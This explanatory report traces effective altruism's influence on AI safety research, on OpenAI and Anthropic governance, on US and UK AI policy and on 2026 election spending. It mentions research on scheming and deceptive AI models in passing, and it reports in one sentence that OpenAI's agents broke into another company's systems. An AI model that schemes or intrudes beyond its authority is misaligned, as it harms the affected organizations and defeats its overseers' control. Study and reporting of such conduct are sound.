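The two groups of researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. Many of the collaborations between the fields depended on a small group of authors. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, that share rose to 91 percent. The division is less complete than these figures suggest, because their keyword method found that 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had touched on both subjects.

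Safety researchers can also be cut off from the rest of computer science. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked people outside academia why they didn't publish at the usual conferences. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Many of them live in the Bay Area or London, share offices and friends, and depend on the same few donors.

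Such a group can mistake a popular idea for a real finding. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the leaders of Anthropic and to grantmakers. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability were reinventing known methods. Other researchers have compared studies of scheming by AI models to experiments 50 years ago in which scientists hoping to teach apes language read too much into the animals' signs. These researchers want stricter evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

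Safety researchers reply that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Mainstream venues may have blind spots too. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), by the editors of the First Monday issue on AI and power, argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish. Safety researchers have also been moving into mainstream venues quickly, as the rise from 34 papers to 1,282 shows.

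These are good reasons to publish fast, but they don't justify skipping checks afterwards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. One person coded this small sample, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of independent checking extends up to 28 percent. Navaie reports no comparable figure for other AI papers, so the pilot can't show that alignment papers are checked less often.

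Navaie argues that they need to be better. A 99.9 percent success rate may be excellent for a product, but it is irrelevant if the remaining 0.1 percent includes a catastrophe. The proposed code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. Its four levels of disclosure would let authors protect dangerous details and trade secrets by showing some evidence only to approved reviewers. The code would not certify any system as safe. Its main difficulty is that the first laboratory to adopt it would publish more slowly than its rivals and expose more of its mistakes. Navaie therefore looks to institutions to get it adopted. Funders, for example, could refuse to count a result until someone outside the team had checked it.

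### Proposals to bring safety and ethics together

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to settle the dispute by changing the definition. On their "Safety Conception", any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research, whether the harm is a biased loan decision or an AI takeover. They observe that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but act as though bias and privacy were outside their field. Under the broader definition, governments seeking advice on AI safety would also consult people who study discrimination, and funders would compare projects on their merits.

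A name affects who gets invited and funded, so this would make some difference. But a donor who cares only about extinction would call her program something else, and the two groups would still disagree about what is most urgent. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh offer effective altruists a more practical reason to welcome a broader field. If the public believes that safety is only about extinction, people who doubt that AI will cause it will resist safety measures they might otherwise support.

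Roytburg and Miller propose shared research programs and venues. They suggest that ethics and safety researchers already work on similar problems under different names. Ethicists ask companies to explain automated decisions to the people affected, and interpretability researchers try to find out how a model reached its answer. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society helped run a workshop where both groups discussed such questions. Ahmed spoke there about the safety community's ties to effective altruism, and granted that the community's overlapping beliefs had made it enviably effective at building its field.

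Toxicity filters would be a good place for safety and ethics teams to start working together. A safety team knows how attackers get around a filter, and an ethics team knows how to find out whom it wrongly blocks. They could test the same filter without agreeing on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and the company would learn about both kinds of failure before release.

### AI safety without effective altruism

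Many people who came to AI safety through effective altruism no longer call themselves effective altruists. One member called this trend a tidal wave in an EA Forum post written after 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus to AI. The post gives a partly fictionalized account of a retreat run by a local group that had taken a neutral name. Only three or four of about 25 people were vegetarian or vegan, whereas the writer would once have expected about 70 percent, and a talk on earning to give mildly offended a few of them. The account is anecdotal, and no survey yet shows how many people have dropped the label.

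There are sensible reasons to drop it. Someone can want safe AI without caring about the welfare of hens or giving away a tenth of her income, and a movement that asks for all three will have fewer allies. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer, argues that technical people worried about extinction raised the alarm before building a coalition that appealed to the public. The forum writer accepts that labels have unwanted associations and that not everyone needs to mention where their ideas came from.

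The writer fears that people will forget what the work was for. An organization takes on modest, respectable projects to gain influence, intending to use it later against the largest risks. By then it has hired people who never shared that aim, and its founders have come to enjoy the meetings for their own sake. A commenter added that the organization may also wait too long to act, because it can always gain more influence. Effective altruists used to ask one another regularly whether their work did more good than the alternatives, but an AI policy institute has no particular reason to ask whether its staff would do more good campaigning against factory farming.

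AI safety is effective altruism's most visible project, so if the most successful people in the field disown the movement, it will also find it harder to recruit thoughtful students for any cause. The writer thinks even people who leave effective altruism are mistaken to disparage it, because outsiders will go on connecting it with AI safety.

In the same post, the writer complains that a summary of risks in BlueDot's course covered discrimination, copyright and the exploitation of workers before the dangers the writer regards as real, and that some people finished the course without seeming to know about existential risk. The writer says that making AI less racist isn't enough by the standard of the long-run future. The post supports the long-held suspicion among AI ethics researchers that safety researchers think this way. Ethics researchers might therefore welcome a field that had moved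 away from effective altruism, since it would have more room for the harms they study.

Dropping the effective altruism name may not change the research much. EA-linked donors still supplied about four-fifths of philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025, and an institute that has removed "effective altruism" from its website may have the same funder and research agenda as before. The research will change more if newcomers who never shared the movement's aims begin to run the institutes and choose the grants.

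## Links with OpenAI and Anthropic

Effective altruists have mostly tried to influence AI companies from outside, by funding research and training people the companies later hire. A few also sat on the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, invested in them early or took senior jobs there. It is fairly easy to document who gave money and who held which post, but much harder to show that either company would have acted differently without them.

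### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with another director. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what OpenAI would do with the money.

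Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few groups that employed top researchers and openly aimed to build transformative AI. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted that description. It expected working with such a group to make AI safety more respectable and help researchers who wanted to study it. If transformative AI came soon, the partnership would also give Open Philanthropy a voice in policy, and it expected OpenAI to have far more influence than organizations that only worked on reducing risks. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

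When OpenAI launched, it emphasized distributing AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy thought it might prove important to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between the two organizations.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties may have helped the two organizations understand each other, but they made it hard for Karnofsky to judge OpenAI as an outsider would.

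Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI mainly gained the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI risk. But the money also mattered, as the grant made up nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million in total donations that OpenAI later reported receiving.

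The board seat's effect is hard to judge. In 2019, while Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Amodei, Christiano and colleagues published their best-known early paper on learning from human feedback three months after the grant, too soon for the grant to have contributed much. Open Philanthropy had planned a more detailed review at the end of the grant's three years, which would partly assess whether OpenAI had made concrete changes, but it seems never to have published one. In an interview quoted in the EA Forum post *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, Karnofsky said the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time. He also acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has done the world more harm than good.

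### The removal of Sam Altman

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, publicly blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism.

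Some evidence supports Khosla's view. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, had clear links to the movement, and McCauley had been on a board of Effective Ventures. Weeks earlier, Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own model, and Altman had complained about it. When executives warned during the crisis that the company might collapse, Toner reportedly answered that this could be consistent with its mission. The board also discussed a merger with Anthropic.

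But the board had six members, and removing Altman took four votes. The other two votes came from Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, neither of whom was known as an effective altruist. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

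Toner's account, in a podcast in May 2024, was also mostly about honesty. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. She also said he had lied to other directors to try to remove her. Safety was part of her complaint, since a board can't supervise safety work if it gets false information about it, but a director of any philosophy could object to that.

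After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed his removal and concluded that the board had acted because its relationship with him had broken down and it no longer trusted him. It found that worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the decision, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The review was not a fully independent check, because OpenAI commissioned it and published only a summary. Toner and Sutskever agree with the summary that lost trust was the main cause, but disagree that Altman could stay.

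The evidence therefore does not establish that the dismissal was an effective altruist action. Toner's remark about the mission is the best sign that the movement's ideas affected how she weighed the company's survival. But OpenAI's charter, which put its duty to humanity ahead of any duty to investors or staff, could also explain the remark.

### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, and started their company the next year. They included Dario and Daniela Amodei, as well as Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, who had both worked on GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. Dario Amodei has said they left over trust and vision, and that it was more productive to build a company on one's own ideas than to argue with someone else's.

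Donors linked to effective altruism supplied much of Anthropic's early money. Tallinn led the first round, which raised $124 million in 2021, some of it from Moskovitz and from Macroscopic Ventures, then called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million in 2022, mostly from Alameda. Those rounds kept Anthropic going when it had no product to sell, but they were only half a percent of the $141.1 billion it had raised by June 2026.

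The personal ties lasted longer. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in 2025. Her brother Dario had taken the 10% Pledge as a student, but both siblings say they aren't effective altruists. Daniela told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated.

These denials may be sincere, but any account of where Anthropic's founders encountered ideas about AI risk, and who first funded the company, must include effective altruism.

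### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. But the directors of such a corporation ordinarily answer only to shareholders, who elect them and can sue them. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that AI might do unusually great harm to people who never do business with the company, and that trustees could make directors consider those people.

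Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. All of the first five trustees had some link to effective altruism, though several links were loose.

| First trustee | Post in 2023 | Link to effective altruism |
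|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Once worked at GiveWell |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action | Runs a charity that GiveWell has long supported |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute | Once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute; founded New Harvest |
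| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy |

Later trustees have come mainly from public life. They include Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic published Robinson's farewell with the news of Cuéllar's appointment. By then, Robinson had spent about two years helping to choose Anthropic's directors while leading the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central charity.

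Yet the people the Trust chose are not known to be effective altruists. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on LessWrong in October, lists them as Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, who once worked in Trump's White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three others. The company's charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so for several months he could have outvoted the Trust's directors if the board had split along those lines.

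Anthropic described the Trust's powers in its S-1 filing. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but would have to elect directors willing to do it. They get advance notice of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give their directors a chance to object.

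The founders elect the other three directors through the company that holds their 50.1 percent of the general vote, and each founder has one vote on how the company uses it. If fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which their special share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

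Outsiders have long doubted whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could resist shareholders. Anthropic announced in 2023 that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but did not give the thresholds. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that the company had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. loops found no such provision in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

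In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote on a narrow set of questions through a separate class of shares, which they get almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If committed effective altruists have pledged unusually large amounts, they will have more influence over the Trust's future than their numbers alone would give them. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which fits its recent choice of trustees.

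The OpenAI crisis suggests that employees also limit the power of Anthropic's trustees. OpenAI's directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they failed because the staff were ready to follow him. Many employees had also been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Anthropic's employees have far more money at stake, so trustees who want to stop a profitable release will need to persuade them as well as win a board vote.

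### The argument for building frontier AI

Anthropic's founders thought powerful AI could be catastrophic and then set out to build it. People who defend this decision usually rely on some version of the following argument:

1. Someone will soon build very powerful AI, whether or not people who worry about safety take part.
2. The most useful safety research requires access to the most capable models.
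3. Only a commercially successful company can afford to build those models.
4. A careful company at the frontier can push its rivals and governments towards better safety practices.
5. These benefits outweigh the harm the company does by speeding up development.
6. The company will stay careful when caution becomes expensive.

The first premise is the replaceability argument applied to a company. It is easy to accept in 2026, when several American and Chinese companies compete at or near the frontier, but it was weaker in 2020, when few organizations trained large language models. Anthropic's founders had helped to show, through GPT-3, how much a model could gain from more data and computing power, so they had contributed to the race they later described as inevitable.

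Anthropic explicitly states the second premise, that safety research needs frontier models. It is partly right, because a small model may be incapable of the deception researchers want to study. But outside groups such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute test advanced models without building them. The premise supports getting access to frontier models, but whether that requires owning a frontier company depends on how much access the companies would otherwise give.

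The third premise has held up best. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That $69.8 billion is about 70 times what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026. No charity could pay it, so a safety-minded developer has to attract customers and investors, and keep up with its competitors to retain them.

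Anthropic calls the mechanism in the fourth premise a "race to the top". The best example is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Anthropic probably deserves some credit for these frameworks, although governments were also pressing companies for such plans before the international summits on AI safety.

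Critics mostly attack the fifth premise. They say that each new competitor makes the others hurry, and that a company with a good reputation attracts talented people who would have refused to work on AI elsewhere. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it, partly to avoid speeding up the race. It released Claude only after ChatGPT had appeared. By 2026 its position was very different. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

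Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how valuable extra time would be. In an invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, and a careful company cuts it by one percentage point but also brings powerful AI forward by a year. The company has helped if people would have used that year to cut the risk by half a point, but it has made the world more dangerous if they would have cut it by two. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, and people who own shares in the company have a reason to guess that the extra year would have reduced the risk only a little.

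The objection also applies to the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI money and credibility in return for a say in its governance, but that arrangement lasted only four years, and OpenAI later released the product that started the commercial race. OpenAI might well have found the money elsewhere. Even so, the episode should make effective altruists less confident that a say in a company's governance is worth what they give for it.

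### The 2026 change to the safety policy

The sixth premise is the easiest to check, because Anthropic had made a written promise that would require sacrifice. Its 2023 policy committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise to delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Without such a lead, it no longer committed to stopping. The new policy also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk.

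Anthropic said that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would no longer be able to do useful research. Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. The company also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. One company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards in the old policy without help from others.

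This position is coherent and follows from the first premise of the argument for building frontier AI. But Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, when it promised to pause. The promise was valuable because Anthropic might have to keep it while competitors continued, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing in that situation. It did follow other parts of the policy when they were tested. In 2025, for example, it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

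Under the existing rules, Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Narasimhan did not join the board until April, so the Trust had at most three directors in February, too few to block the change by themselves. Karnofsky, who has as strong a claim as anyone to represent effective altruism in AI, led the revision. He helped to remove the strictest commitment any leading AI company had made, which is hard to reconcile with some officials' view that the movement makes companies excessively cautious.

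When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Dario Amodei made a new promise that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure. This promise is stronger than the February policy and hard to reconcile with the S-1, under which, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic would slow the pace of frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too. If a model fails its safety tests while a rival is level with Anthropic, the written policy will let the company continue, and only Amodei's promise will commit it to wait.

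## Influence on AI policy and the political reaction

A company that writes its own safety policy can also weaken it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Many effective altruists therefore want governments to set rules that companies can't drop. Since the late 2010s they have paid for policy research, helped place experts in government offices and lobbied for particular bills. Many of the payments are on record, but it is harder to establish which laws they affected.

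### Research centers and fellowships

The biggest recorded investment went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which opened in early 2019. According to CSET, its main funder, Open Philanthropy, added $42 million to its grant, raising the center's funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. By the time of that increase, former CSET staff were working at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress. Other donors gave far less. The Hewlett Foundation gave $2 million in 2019 and $275,000 in 2024, according to its grant records for those years, both titled *Georgetown University*.

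Open Philanthropy also funded established institutions. It gave the RAND Corporation more than $15 million in 2023, according to Politico. It has also supported the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which takes money from defence contractors and technology companies as well. Some smaller groups grew out of the effective altruism movement. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) started at Rethink Priorities, a research group linked to the movement.

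The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship that trains experts on AI and biosecurity and places them in the federal government or think tanks, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Effective altruism's main website advertised the latest round in *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, with placements of 6 to 12 months in organizations such as the Department of Energy and Senate committees. A congressional office with no technical staff gets an expert whose salary it doesn't have to pay. American scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since 1973, but they cover many subjects and have many funders. Horizon works on a few subjects that matter especially to one large donor.

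People and groups with links to EA also worked with the British government. In 2023 it set up the £100 million Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center sat on the taskforce's advisory board. Its first partners included the Center for AI Safety and the testing group now called METR, both of which had received EA-linked money. Jade Leung, who had helped found GovAI and then worked at OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer and later the prime minister's adviser on AI.

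These appointments show that people from the movement's circle helped build Britain's testing program, but they are weaker evidence that the movement persuaded Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, to care about AI safety. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and he wanted Britain to host the first international summit on the subject. The taskforce's board also included the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world.

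### What reporters found in 2023

In October 2023, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that most of several new and well-funded groups had links to effective altruism. The links were of very different kinds:

- IAPS had a money trail. It got its funds from Rethink Priorities, to which Open Philanthropy had given $2.7 million the year before for work on AI governance.
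- Americans for Responsible Innovation had a biographical link. Its co-founder Eric Gastfriend had helped to start an effective altruism group at Harvard, but said he was paying for the new organization entirely by himself.
- The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute also had a biographical link. Its head, Daniel Colson, had once co-directed a project to start such groups at every college. He had since tried to distance himself from the movement, and his first donors were anonymous people in technology and finance.

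IAPS and CNAS did not answer Semafor's questions. Colson's institute said it had already met with two dozen lawmakers, and the Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

Politico's own investigation that month found Horizon fellows, paid with Open Philanthropy money, working on AI in Congress and several federal departments. Critics told Politico that the fellows drew lawmakers' attention to remote dangers and to licensing rules that would favour large companies. Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organization. Politico had described similar connections in Britain a month earlier.

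In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to tell the government when they trained the largest models. RAND acknowledged its staff's role and defended its independence. No other reporting that year linked an EA-funded organization so closely to the text of a rule, but the link doesn't prove that the grants produced the rule. Jason Matheny, RAND's head, had worked in the White House until 2022, and officials there might have sought his help without the grants. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

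### Chip export controls

The most capable AI systems need chips that few companies can design and even fewer can make. In 2020 and 2021, CSET researchers including Saif Khan recommended that the United States and its allies restrict China's access to the equipment for making advanced chips. Khan and CSET's founding director, Matheny, then took jobs in Biden's White House. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of that chipmaking equipment and of the most advanced AI chips.

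The published recommendation, the researchers' later posts and the resemblance between proposal and rule are much stronger evidence of influence than a shared funder would be. But others also wanted to restrict China's access to chip technology. The first Trump administration had pressed the Netherlands to stop a Dutch company from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and had cut off much of the chip supply of the Chinese company Huawei. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended equipment controls in March 2021, though Matheny also served on that commission. Politicians in both parties wanted to slow China's military progress. CSET probably affected the design of the controls more than the decision to impose them.

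Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, designed slower versions that stayed within the limits, and the Commerce Department tightened the rule in October 2023. Nvidia kept lobbying, and in December 2025 Trump announced that it could sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. EA-linked groups and Anthropic want tighter controls. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists export controls among the priorities of Public First Action, which Anthropic funds. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode from after the November elections, Wiblin urged Congress to restore and strengthen the controls. He thinks they would give the United States a stronger position if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China.

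### State laws on frontier AI

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose failures led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help write it. SB 1047 had three. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, according to The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to the movement. Another was Encode Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms. The third, Economic Security Action California, worked on economic inequality and wanted the public computing cluster that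 the bill would have created. Both the movement and groups with other concerns therefore had a documented influence on the first draft.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tested AI models. Critics said he could profit from the bill's audits, and he gave up his stake.

Anthropic asked for changes, and in August Wiener removed a proposed new agency from the bill and limited the state's power to sue over weak precautions when no harm had yet occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

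A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't make companies pay for catastrophes. One of its sponsors was the Secure AI Project, co-founded by Nick Beckstead, the former head of FTX's Future Fund. Newsom also drew on a report by academics he had appointed after the veto.

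New York's RAISE Act went through similar changes. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former software engineer, wrote it with state senator Andrew Gounardes, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. In both states, supporters of strict rules got a bill through the legislature, but a governor under industry pressure decided how strict the law would be.

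### Election spending

In 2022 a super PAC funded by Bankman-Fried, then the movement's richest donor, spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former CSET researcher, in a Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon. Flynn lost badly. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate.

Two networks of such committees fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First wanted stronger safeguards. One of its founders, Brad Carson, also led Americans for Responsible Innovation.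 Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, according to federal election records cited in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

The table uses the totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, except for the last row.

| Spender | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public First network | Over $63 million, by its own count | Electing candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards |
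| Leading the Future network | At least $54 million | Electing candidates who favour light federal rules |
| Fairshake | $166 million | Defending the cryptocurrency industry |
| Elon Musk | Over $445 million | Candidates and causes he supports |
| Anthropic | $40 million to Public First Action | Public education and policy work |

CNBC's narrower count, which covers what both camps had reported spending directly on federal candidates by October 20, gives lower figures. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* gives CNBC's totals as about $39 million for the groups favouring safeguards and $34 million for Leading the Future, the industry's main network. On either count, the safety side spent somewhat more. But Leading the Future had more in reserve, with $140 million in announced commitments and over $20 million left at the end.

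None of this shows how much of Public First's money came from effective altruists. Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network, doesn't have to name its donors. In June 2026 it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Leading the Future's money was also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's finding that the super PAC routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

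Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its gifts can be used to influence an election, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first as money for candidates. Both can be partly right, because a restricted gift may free up other money for elections. Suppose a group has $60 million and plans to spend $20 million on education and $40 million on elections. If a company gives it another $20 million for education only, the group can spend its full $60 million on elections. If the group had planned no educational work, the gift would add nothing to its election budget. Outsiders would need to see Public First Action's budget from before the gift to tell which case applies.

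The most expensive contest was Bores's June primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The two networks spent more than $21 million on it, about $15 million of that in his favour, and he lost by 39 percent to 35 percent. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not clearly a defeat for regulation. The race also hurt the industry's network. Brockman dropped plans for a second $25 million gift after OpenAI employees protested.

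In November, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First had supported won, including Wiener. Leading the Future had a higher success rate, 41 of 48, but it had spent mostly on safe seats. In Florida, it spent more than $2 million on a candidate for governor who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

### The attacks of 2026

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI adviser, attacked the movement for months before the administration took up the same criticism. In April 2026 he shared an article in The Dossier about Humans First, a group that warned conservatives about AI, and called it "a censorship power play". According to The Dossier, NBC News acknowledged that staff of the Center for AI Safety had founded the group. The claim about who founded the group has better support than the newsletter's claim that it was fake, since the founders may have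 sincerely wanted to reach conservatives. But people who joined had good reason to want to know who had started it.

Sacks also argued that EA-linked organizations formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that was pushing for tough regulation and would make the United States less competitive. His phrase reached a wider audience in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone, and within days Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman and Musk broadly agreed with Amodei, while Trump called the fears a hoax.

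The Defense Department's technology office then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. On September 15 Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. The department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused in February to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement.

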